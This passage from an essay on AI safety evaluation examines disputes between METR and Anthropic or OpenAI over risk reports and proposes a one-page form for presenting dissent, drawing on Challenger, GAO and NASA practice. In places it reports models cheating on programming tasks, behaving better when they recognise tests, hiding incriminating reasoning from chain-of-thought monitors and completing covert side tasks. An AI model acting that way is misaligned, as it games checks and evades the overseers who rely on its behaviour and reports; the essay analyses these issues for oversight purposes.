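4. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low in those fields too.

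METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it the survey questions and other unpublished material. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April.

The factual dispute was about step 3. Five of the 16 employees had at first given more worrying answers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had said the model could probably become a replacement within three months, and two had said this was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

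Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company said this person "was clearly answering something different". It had counted the missing answer as a no. METR objected that the published result was inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one had not answered.

One answer in 16 barely changes an estimate of the risk. But the person who gave it had first given a worrying response, and "none" sounds much more reassuring than "fifteen of sixteen, after we went back to some of them".

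METR had bigger problems with the survey's method. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use their answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

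Two of METR's objections concerned Anthropic's inferences. METR thought AI research was probably a good proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. The survey was about replacing researchers, so even a perfect version would not have ruled this out.

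METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did the lack of any credible report, after months of use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient.

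Anthropic could not have known about those months of public use when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in May doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons in February. An evaluator reviewing the same argument before release would have had to ask for more evidence or reject the conclusion. METR said that without outside evidence, it would have requested much more information for its own review, and might have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied that information.

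### Why METR published two reviews

METR published two versions of this review on 8 May. The original assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounted for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. One would acknowledge the missing answer, and the other would add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements, as in the survey question. METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated version but kept all the others and its conclusion that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

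METR told readers to prefer the original version because it "represents our review of the report as originally received". In the original summary, METR says it has a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the updated summary, METR says it has none, and only a footnote explains that this assumes a correction Anthropic had yet to make. Someone who read only the updated summary would think Anthropic had reported the survey accurately from the start.

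The updated version is still useful because readers need to know which objections still apply to Anthropic's corrected report, and it would be unfair to keep criticising the company for an error it has fixed. METR also promised a further review if other changes in the corrected report affected its opinion.

METR did not always keep such a full record. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains only METR's assessment of Anthropic's last draft, with a footnote giving the number of issues in an earlier version. Readers could see that about half the issues were gone, but not which ones. METR published two versions for the first time in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It also listed every issue it had removed.

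| Report under review | Significant issues, earlier and later version | Minor issues, earlier and later version |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The figures for the pilot come from METR's footnote, and the others come from counting the issues in its reviews. The pilot figures understate how much Anthropic changed, because some issues in the final version were new. Anthropic also had not yet published the pilot report when METR raised its objections, and rewriting a draft is easier than correcting a report that people have already read.

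The number of issues a developer resolves is a poor measure of how well it responded. Anthropic could resolve a minor issue by adding one word, whereas improving its survey would have required asking its staff new questions. An evaluator that published only a score would give developers a reason to fix the easy problems first.

### Which disagreements were settled

This table covers the main disputes in the six reviews, in order of publication.

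| Review | Point in dispute | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Whether OpenAI's tests brought out the model's full abilities | Method | Mostly settled |
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | What level of capability OpenAI counts as "High" | Acceptable risk | Open |
| Pilot, October 2025 | Whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Fact | Settled |
| Pilot, October 2025 | Whether the model could hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing | Inference | Open |
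| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Whether safety tests work on a model that recognises them | Method | Open |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Whether all 16 employees had answered no | Fact | METR expected a correction |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Whether the survey could rule out dangerous abilities | Method | Open |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Whether a model that can't replace a researcher is low-risk | Inference | Open |
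| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Whether Anthropic's methods supported its risk estimate | Method | METR kept its conclusions |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold | Inference | Open |

"Open" means that METR still held the objection when it published its review. Developers may have dealt with some of these objections later.

### Checking the facts

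The clearest case of an evaluator correcting a developer comes from the pilot. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning while still behaving badly. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

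Anthropic evidently didn't know the right answer when it filled in the checklist, so an evaluator that accepted its first answer would have repeated an honest mistake. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack. METR managed to interview only one person before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies, which is a useful but very small check.

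In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic resolved some issues by answering questions privately. An automated scan for tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed on 4% of the model's training tasks. Anthropic told METR about this and said that people had done a basic check of the unscanned tasks, which didn't look more worrying than the rest. This and other information about the scans led METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor.

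Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The correction made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

When a developer answers a question privately, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement of the answer. METR reduced this problem by marking three issues as "resolved by private correspondence" and describing what each was about. Anthropic then added the missing information for one of them to its revised report, so readers could see it.

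### Objections to the method

The gpt-oss review shows that a developer can fix its methods quickly if the evaluator asks in time. Before releasing the model, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain it to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks by trying to do so itself. It asked METR and others to review the experiments because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat them. METR's summary of the review (2025) lists 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

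One urgent request concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in this test could have affected whether OpenAI treated a model as highly dangerous. In response, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version and trained gpt-oss on more material resembling the test.

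OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR counted eight. The difference may be one of the six urgent requests, for clear danger thresholds, which METR considered only partly met. METR counted the other five as done.

This is a good record, but OpenAI had limited what METR could ask for. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. A request for a six-month study would have been out of scope, even if the company needed one. The high success rate on urgent requests partly reflects this limit.

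Problems that take longer to fix tend to come up again in later reviews. In the October 2025 pilot, METR warned that Claude Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR's March 2026 review centred on the same concern, and METR said Anthropic needed to investigate how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests and how this affected its behaviour. METR had some evidence that Anthropic's tests were missing problems. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks.

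By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". These changes brought the company closer to METR's position, although METR's reviews may not have been the reason. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal report. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

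Criticism of methods can go both ways. Jurkovic and colleagues improved their own methodology in response to feedback from Anthropic, without changing their conclusions.

The dispute about surveys is also hard to settle because it isn't clear whether employees tend to overstate or understate a model's abilities. METR worried that the wording of Anthropic's survey would lead people to understate what the model could do. But in METR's later study, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, since faster work on individual tasks need not speed up the whole company equally. Even so, the gap is a good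 reason not to base a safety case on employees' opinions of the model.

### Drawing different conclusions from the same evidence

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to be hiding dangerous goals. It reasoned that any effective plan to hide them would be complex, and that the model could not work one out without writing down its reasoning, where a monitor might notice it. METR replied that hiding a goal might be simple enough to become a habit. If training had penalized a model for writing down certain thoughts, it could learn to leave them out without planning to.

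METR and Anthropic mostly disagreed about how such a model would think, so more records would not have settled the dispute. METR left the objection in its final review but still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models made serious hidden misalignment seem unlikely.

Anthropic can sometimes settle a dispute over its reasoning by rewriting the argument. In the first version of its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic claimed that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR objected that they could also come from earlier stages, but dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Changes like this take little work, but they commit the developer to a claim that others can test.

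The dispute over the August 2026 report was harder to resolve. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

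METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". As with the survey, the public statement was neater and more reassuring than the evidence behind it. This time the statement was probably true as written, so the objection was easier to dismiss as a quibble about wording.

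The wording mattered because Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerned how much AI could speed up the company's research. METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's companion study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold looked "already crossed". This was her own view of the more recent evidence, whereas the formal review covered the mid-July models.

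More data may not settle the question soon. METR's companion study estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That range is consistent with the pace having either less than doubled or more than doubled. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, as quoted by ETV Bharat, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its safety policy.

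Anthropic could avoid such arguments by deciding in advance how to handle uncertainty. For example, it might treat a threshold as crossed once its own staff think there is more than a 20% chance that it has been. METR and Anthropic could then disagree about the exact speed and still agree that the precautions should begin.

### How much risk is acceptable

METR has rarely challenged a developer openly over how much risk is acceptable, partly because of its assignments. Anthropic asked it to comment on arguments about the size of a risk, and METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Someone could accept that estimate and still think that a better chatbot doesn't justify a non-negligible chance of catastrophe.

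The scope of METR's gpt-oss review excluded whether OpenAI should release the model and whether the company had set its danger thresholds at the right level. METR asked only that OpenAI state clearly what would count as High capability, and why. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that took in test results, safeguards and other factors. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't reveal them.

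Secret thresholds make it hard for outsiders to check a developer's decision. Suppose a model scores 62% on a biology test and the developer announces that it is below the danger threshold. The announcement is accurate if the threshold was already 65% before the test. But if the threshold was 60% and the developer raised it after seeing the score, the developer has accepted more risk without saying so. METR suggested that developers publish their thresholds before testing, or at least share them with outside reviewers.

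Thresholds may need some flexibility because a fixed number can become outdated when researchers find a mistake in a test, as happened with ProtocolQA, and a single score doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. A developer could still write down its threshold in advance and explain any later change. In its November 2025 account of the review, OpenAI mentioned "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed", although METR had written a month earlier that it still had concerns about the thresholds. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would probably not have guessed that an urgent request was still partly unmet.

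OpenAI also asked METR to remove a passage from its summary that compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. The comparison was meant to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear thresholds. METR said that its conclusions were unchanged and disclosed the removal in a footnote, but readers lost some of the evidence about the main point still in dispute.

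### Disputes that never become public

All these reviews appeared with the developer's permission or under rules it had accepted. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of March, May and 20 October 2026, and OpenAI had to approve the gpt-oss summary. Outsiders cannot tell how many other disputes ended with a company blocking a review or an evaluator giving up before writing one.

This makes it risky to generalise from METR's agreement with Anthropic. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews and reject the developer's conclusion in five of them. If developers allow evaluators to publish all 15 favourable reviews but only one unfavourable review, the public will see one rejection in 16 reviews, or about 6%, when the true rate is 25%. These numbers are invented, and no public evidence shows that either company blocked a METR review. Serious disagreements do sometimes become public, as when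 Anthropic disclosed Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

Developers also affect the record by choosing what evaluators review. A company might invite outsiders to examine a report it is confident about and withhold a weaker one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote. METR still reviewed two sections of that report, by arrangement with the company itself.

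Other disputes go unrecorded because the parties settle them early. If an engineer corrects a figure an hour after an evaluator queries it, nobody may think it worth recording. Evaluators may have more influence on developers than their published reviews suggest. The public record probably leaves out both the easiest disputes and the most serious ones, so it can't show how often evaluators get their way.

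Anthropic agreed to let METR say publicly, throughout the February and March reviews, that it was reviewing the company's report. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, journalists could have asked why. Evaluators could make this routine by keeping a public register of every review they start, listing the developer, subject, start date and expected publication date. Anyone could then see which reviews were overdue, and the entries would reveal no technical secrets.

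## How should a disagreement be presented to the decision-maker?

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on the cold morning of 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching in such cold. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about this advice, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

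An evaluator's objection could pass through several managers and reach the head of an AI company as a note that the matter is closed. Auditors, NASA and the US nuclear regulator have rules for keeping such objections visible. A developer could combine these rules into a one-page form for its own release decisions.

### How the objection got lost

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. Rubber gets harder in the cold, so the seals might close too slowly. The coldest seals on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past a seal on that flight. The forecast for the Challenger launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

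Thiokol presented its concerns to NASA managers in a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the cold might not be the cause. One NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

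Thiokol conferred in private for about 30 minutes, during which two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management did this at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

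The objection then disappeared in stages:

1. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.
2. Thiokol faxed NASA the new recommendation, signed by one of the four managers.
3. At about 11:30 p.m. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, spoke to the head of the shuttle programme about the weather at sea, where ships were going to recover the boosters. He left out the argument over the seals because he considered it resolved at his own level.
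4. At about 5 a.m. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, asked what had happened. He learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against the launch, but that everyone now agreed. He didn't pass this on either.

Lucas knew there had been an objection, but he didn't know that the engineers still held it. He testified that he would have opposed the launch if he had known that almost all of them were against it. A decision-maker therefore needs to know whether the people who raised a concern changed their minds or were overruled.

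The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This may be easier to say after a disaster. The commission also studied a failed launch, so its findings don't show how often engineers had objected to launches that went well. But even if most such objections were unfounded, the officials could have questioned the engineers directly before deciding.

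The call had also reversed the burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who held out, to quantify his concerns, he couldn't. The launch went ahead on inconclusive evidence that would have stopped it under the normal rule. AI developers must also choose between these rules when a safety test is inconclusive, and the decision-maker should be able to see which one the staff applied.

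### Four ways to present a disagreement

| Form | What the decision-maker gets | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reconciled report | A single text that both sides accept | It is quick to read, and writing it clears up mistakes | The compromise may hide an objection that someone still holds |
| One report with a dissent | The main author's findings, with the objection attached | There is a clear conclusion | The main author frames the dispute |
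| Two statements side by side | Each side's case, at similar length | Neither side can reword the other's case | A weak argument may look as good as a strong one |
| A hearing | Both sides in the room | The decision-maker can ask questions | Rank and speaking skill may count for more than evidence |

Thiokol's fax, like a reconciled report, gave NASA one recommendation from the whole company, although the engineers had not agreed to it. The conference call was more like a hearing, but the officials who would approve the launch weren't on it, and Thiokol was arguing with a major customer.

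People can also misunderstand an objection they hear in person. Rockwell, another contractor, was worried about ice on the launch pad, but the commission found that the decision-makers did not clearly understand that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes the commission's chairman, William Rogers, telling four senior officials that recommendations "were not fully understood by you or conveyed to you". A written statement would have helped with both problems.

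The best form depends on the kind of disagreement. If METR and Anthropic disagree about how many employees answered a survey question, someone can check the records and correct the report, so the decision-maker shouldn't have to read two accounts. If they draw different conclusions from the same survey, two short statements would be clearer than a merged text, which would probably end up with a vague phrase such as "some uncertainty remains". A disagreement over how much risk to accept is for the decision-maker to settle, so it makes sense for them to hear both sides in person.

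A developer could combine these forms. The two sides would first agree on as many facts as they could, then set out their remaining differences side by side on one page. If those differences could change the decision, the decision-maker would also meet both sides.

### What auditing standards require

Government auditors in the United States present their findings and the audited organisation's reply in one report. They follow rules from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Under GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors should ask the organisation for its views on their findings and include its written comments in the report, in full or in summary. If officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it.

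GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) requires auditors to consider whether officials who dispute a finding are right. The auditors should change the report if the officials' comments are valid and well supported, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. An organisation can't block a report by refusing to comment, because the auditors may issue it anyway with a note that they received no comments. The 2024 revision is the current one and applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

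These rules don't bind AI evaluators. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's arguments and describes the corrections METR expected, but it includes no reply from Anthropic to the remaining objections. A one-paragraph reply would have told readers whether Anthropic agreed with METR's criticism of its staff survey and, if not, why.

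GAO's approach gives the auditors the last word, which is reasonable because they are the independent party. With an AI risk report, the developer usually writes the main document and the evaluator comments on it. Copying GAO's format unchanged would therefore give the last word to the developer, which wants to release the model.

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2024) are for auditors who work inside an organisation, not third-party evaluators. Under these standards, a head of internal audit who concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates must discuss it with senior management. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the head of internal audit must take it to the board, but isn't responsible for resolving the risk.

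The accompanying guidance recommends keeping a record of each such case. The record should state the risk, why it is a concern, why management did not follow the auditors' recommendation, who accepted the risk, and the date of the discussion. A manager who has to sign for a risk by name will probably look at it more carefully than one who can later say that the company decided.

This rule works only if the organisation has written down how much risk it tolerates and the auditor can see it.

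The same standards require the head of internal audit to send a correction of any significant error to everyone who received the original. For an AI company, this would mean sending the correction to the chief executive as well as posting it on the website. Someone who decided to release a model after reading that none of 16 employees was worried should hear directly that one of them never answered the question.

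### How NASA and the nuclear regulator handle dissent

NASA now has a procedure for objections like Boisjoly's. It defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in the agency's best interest. The disagreement must be important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. According to a NASA presentation (2023), a dissent can rise level by level to the agency's head. Officials called Technical Authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide it through the process. Projects may help fund these officials, but not in a way that could influence their technical judgement.

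NASA's project management rules, NPR 7120.5, have the two sides describe their dispute in a joint document. It sets out the facts they agree on, their differing positions with the reasons and likely effects, and what each side recommends. A representative of each view approves the text before it goes to the next level up. This would have prevented the misunderstanding with Lucas, since the engineers would have had to approve any report that everyone agreed.

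NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older guide, lets team members agree with a pending decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a dissent. Boisjoly told the commission that he accepted management's right to decide after hearing from engineers, and that he had done all he could to stop the launch. When the NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, silence could have meant any of these three positions. Asking each person to state their position aloud would have made the answer much clearer.

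NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says that people who want a higher-level review must tell the decision-maker that their concern is a dissenting opinion. This requirement makes it harder for a manager to treat the objection as an ordinary technical question that staff have already dealt with, but it also puts the burden on someone who may fear for their job. An outside evaluator has less to fear from the developer's managers than an employee does, but it may still worry about losing access.

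The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, brings in people who weren't part of a disagreement to review it. Under its Management Directive 10.159, an employee can submit a written "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews it, with one member drawn from names the employee has suggested. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision and explains it in writing. The employee can appeal, and can ask the agency to publish the case file.

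A fresh panel is less likely to defend a position its members have already taken, but its review may take months. NASA's joint document would be more useful to an evaluator who objects a few days before a release. A panel would suit recurring disputes, such as whether safety tests still work on a model that recognises them. One member could be chosen from a list the evaluator proposed, as in the nuclear agency's process.

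### Experiments on structured disagreement

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three ways for groups to make business recommendations in a laboratory:

- **Consensus:** The members discussed the problem until they agreed.
- **Devil's advocacy:** Part of the group made recommendations, and the rest criticised them.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** Part of the group made recommendations, and the rest prepared a rival plan based on opposing assumptions.

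Groups that used either form of structured disagreement made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups, and those that used dialectical inquiry identified the best ones. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than advice from a single expert. The comparison between dialectical inquiry and expert advice was inconclusive. This is some reason to think that an evaluator can help by criticising a developer's argument, even without a rival plan for the release.

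These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI evaluations. Participants argued for positions the researchers had assigned, whereas an evaluator normally believes its own objection. They had no contracts or careers at stake, and nobody tested whether a written page helps an executive who wasn't part of the discussion. Still, the experiments make it less likely that the text everyone is happy with also leads to the best decision. The lower satisfaction is also a practical problem, because developers may not invite back an evaluator they found unpleasant to argue with.

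### A one-page form

Guidance written for AI evaluators doesn't answer this question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends sharing an evaluation's purpose, methods, uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest, but doesn't explain how to present a developer's disagreement. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to run automated tests but excludes the interpretation of results.

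The rules from other fields suggest a form with eight parts:

1. **The claim.** This is the exact sentence in dispute, including which models it covers. Two sides can argue for weeks without noticing that one of them means "can't fully automate research" and the other "can't greatly speed it up".
2. **What both sides accept.** As in NASA's joint document, this saves the decision-maker from reading about things that nobody disputes.
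3. **Each side's position in its own words.** A limit of about 100 words each would keep the form to one page. Neither side may edit the other's text.
4. **The kind of disagreement.** It may be about facts, methods, inferences or acceptable risk.
5. **Confidence.** Each side gives a probability or a range if it can, and says how much the dispute affects its overall conclusion. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR said that its main disagreement had "slightly reduced" its confidence in the report's conclusion, which is much more useful than listing the objection alone.
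6. **The cost of each possible error.** One error is to go ahead when the danger is real, and the other is to wait when it isn't.
7. **What evidence would settle the dispute.** This includes who could collect it and how long it would take.
8. **The decision and the reasons for it.** The decision-maker signs and dates this part, as the internal auditors' guidance suggests.

The sixth part deals with the burden of proof. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss from going ahead if it is, and D the cost of waiting if it isn't. If waiting would prevent the loss, it is the cheaper choice when

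p × L > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (L + D)

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless delay would cost $10 million and an accident $990 million. Waiting would then be cheaper whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. The evaluator would only have to give good reason to think that the chance is above 1%, not prove that the model is dangerous. The developer would have to show that the chance is lower.

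Nobody can reliably price a catastrophe, so the result is only a rough guide, but it helps show what kind of evidence the decision-maker needs. If the decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 1%, the "<50% chance" answer in Anthropic's survey is almost useless. METR recommended adding a "<1% chance" option or letting people enter any percentage.

The oversight unit would assemble the form and give both sides an exact copy of what the decision-maker receives. The evaluator could then see if someone had shortened its objection to "concerns raised and resolved". If either side missed the deadline, the unit would send the form anyway and note the missing response, as in a government audit. The decision-maker would see the full version, and the public could get a version with sensitive details removed.

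### The form filled in for METR and Anthropic

This table shows how the form might have looked on 27 April 2026, when METR sent Anthropic its two versions of the review. Neither organisation used such a form. The entries on the decision and the consequences of error are invented, and the others come from METR's review.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The claim does not cover Claude Mythos Preview. |
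| Both sides accept | The risk is very low. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research. In the survey, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one never directly answered. |
| Anthropic's position | Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research, which is "sufficient to consider the risks from this threat model low for the time being". |
| METR's position | "The evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this." The survey was too small and its answers too coarse. AI could also speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. |
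| Kind of disagreement | Method: whether the survey could rule out dangerous abilities. Inference: whether a model that can't fully automate AI research poses little risk in any field. |
| Confidence | Both call the risk very low, without a percentage. METR is uncertain whether the lack of full automation is enough to show this. |
| Cost if the claim is wrong | A model that could automate dangerous research stays in use without stronger precautions. |
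| Cost if METR's doubts are unfounded | Anthropic spends staff time on a better survey and further tests. |
| Evidence that would settle it | A larger survey with neutral wording and finer answers. Data on how quickly AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. Comparisons of AI with human experts in other risky fields, by someone with expertise METR lacks. |
| Decision and reasons | Keep offering Opus 4.6, because METR's tests and months of public use support the claim. Do not rely on the same survey for a more capable model. Signed and dated by the chief executive. |

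The completed form shows that the two sides agreed about the model but disagreed about the argument. It also shows that METR could not settle every point itself. METR lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it had not looked deeply into whether AI research is a good guide to other fields, and a decision-maker who wanted an answer to that would have to ask someone else.

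### What a pass or fail verdict would have hidden

If METR had been limited to "pass" or "fail", it might have passed Anthropic's report, since it agreed with the main conclusion. The decision-maker could then have assumed that the survey was good enough to use again. But METR's agreement relied partly on the model's record after release, which a new model wouldn't have.

A pass could also mislead people about which models are safe. Someone who heard only that Anthropic had passed its outside review might well think the pass included Mythos Preview, which the claim did not cover.

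A "fail" would have been misleading in a different way. METR (2026) had other evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of this kind, though the original report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. A failing grade could have led Anthropic to withdraw the model anyway, or led its staff to ignore METR's grades.

METR's review rated five of the report's main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with four of them. It marked the fifth, that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research, "Uncertain". A single grade would have hidden this doubt, which was the review's most useful warning because that part of the argument would be the hardest to defend as models got better at speeding up research.

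The evaluator doesn't have to reduce its finding to one word, even when a decision needs a yes or no answer and a busy executive may prefer a grade to a page of text. The executive can give the yes or no answer in the last part of the form.

### Do side-by-side statements help weak arguments?

Putting two statements next to each other can make them look equally credible. If an evaluator has 200 test results and the developer has only a hunch that the tests were unfair, giving each 100 words makes the developer's case look stronger than it is. A company that wants to release a model could use this format to create doubt about a solid finding. An evaluator could also misuse it by objecting to every release.

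The oversight unit can reduce this problem by adding a short assessment of which argument it finds stronger and why, without changing either statement. GAO's auditors do something similar when they print an official's objection and then explain why they reject it. In the example, the unit might write that the developer had not named any unfair test. Since the unit usually works for the developer, both sides should see its assessment before the decision and be able to add one sentence in reply.

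The two sides should also settle factual disputes before they fill in the form, if the records are available in time. A developer that claims a test used the wrong version of the model should have to produce the log. If it can't, the two sides should note that on the form. Minor objections can go in an appendix, because a page with 15 complaints about wording would make an important objection easy to miss.

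Letting managers remove arguments they consider weak would be riskier. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers' case looked weak because they had little data on cold seals, they couldn't quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past a seal in warm weather. A rule that let only well-supported objections reach the top would have kept theirs out. The form would have shown that their evidence was thin, but also that launching could destroy the shuttle if they were right, while waiting for warmer weather would delay the launch.

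To deserve this much attention, someone making a weakly supported argument about a terrible outcome should at least be able to describe how it could happen and what evidence would change their mind, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Boisjoly could do both. He explained how cold would slow the seals, and he had been trying since October to get data on how well they sprang back into shape.

Developers could also keep the completed forms and compare them with what happened later. If an evaluator had predicted serious misuse of ten models and nobody had misused any of them, the decision-maker could reasonably give that evaluator's next warning less weight. Similarly, a safety team's views could be given less weight if it had dismissed several objections that later proved correct. This wouldn't work well for rare catastrophes, because ten releases without a catastrophe provide very little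 evidence about a 1% risk. It would work better for predictions that people can check within months, such as whether users will get around a safeguard or whether a better test will change a model's score.

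## Can a developer go ahead when its evaluator objects?

Under their own policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can each release a model that an evaluator has advised against. None of the policies requires the company to wait for the evaluator's agreement, or even to answer the objection in writing. The one-page form would present the objection to the decision-maker, who could still reject it. An objection can still stop a release if it persuades someone inside the company who has the power to block it.

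### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that might enable severe harm through biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The current version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A release decision goes through these steps:

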